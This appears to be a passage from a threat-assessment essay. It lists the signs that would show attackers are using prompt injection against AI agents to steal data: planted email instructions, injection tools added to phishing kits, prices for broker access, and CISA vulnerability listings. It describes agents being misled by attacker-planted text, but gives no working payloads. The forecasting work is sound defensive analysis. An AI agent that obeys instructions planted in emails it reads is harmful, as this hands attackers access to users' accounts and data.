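The clearest warning would be a report from incident responders that attackers had used an agent to get in and steal something. One such theft would show that an attacker had completed every stage, including those that laboratory tests leave out. Several thefts at unrelated firms, with similar wording in the text the attackers planted, would show that attackers could reuse the exploit with little effort.

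Injection tools built into ordinary phishing kits would matter more than the separate products Proofpoint found on sale. The kits' existing customers would get the exploit at almost no extra cost, so the $20,000 adoption cost in the earlier example would nearly disappear. They could also add the exploit to the phishing emails they already send. Tycoon 2FA's quick switch to device-code phishing suggests that such a change could spread within weeks.

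Account prices are also worth watching. If brokers raised the price of an ordinary company account from $700 to several thousand dollars, a free way in through an agent would save criminals more, even if the agent had not changed. Advertisements for access gained through agents would be more direct evidence that these vulnerabilities help attackers, especially if the same sellers kept offering such access for months.

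Email providers could supply an early sign by publishing how many messages contain instructions for agents and how often agents follow them. More of these messages might only mean that more people are experimenting, but if agents follow the instructions more often, the estimate of end-to-end success should rise.

CISA might also list a flaw that attackers exploit by misleading an agent with text. That would be stronger evidence than another Langflow entry, but it would probably appear after the first victims had been attacked. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 exploited flaws that VulnCheck saw on its own servers, so the lack of such an entry is little reason to lower an estimate.
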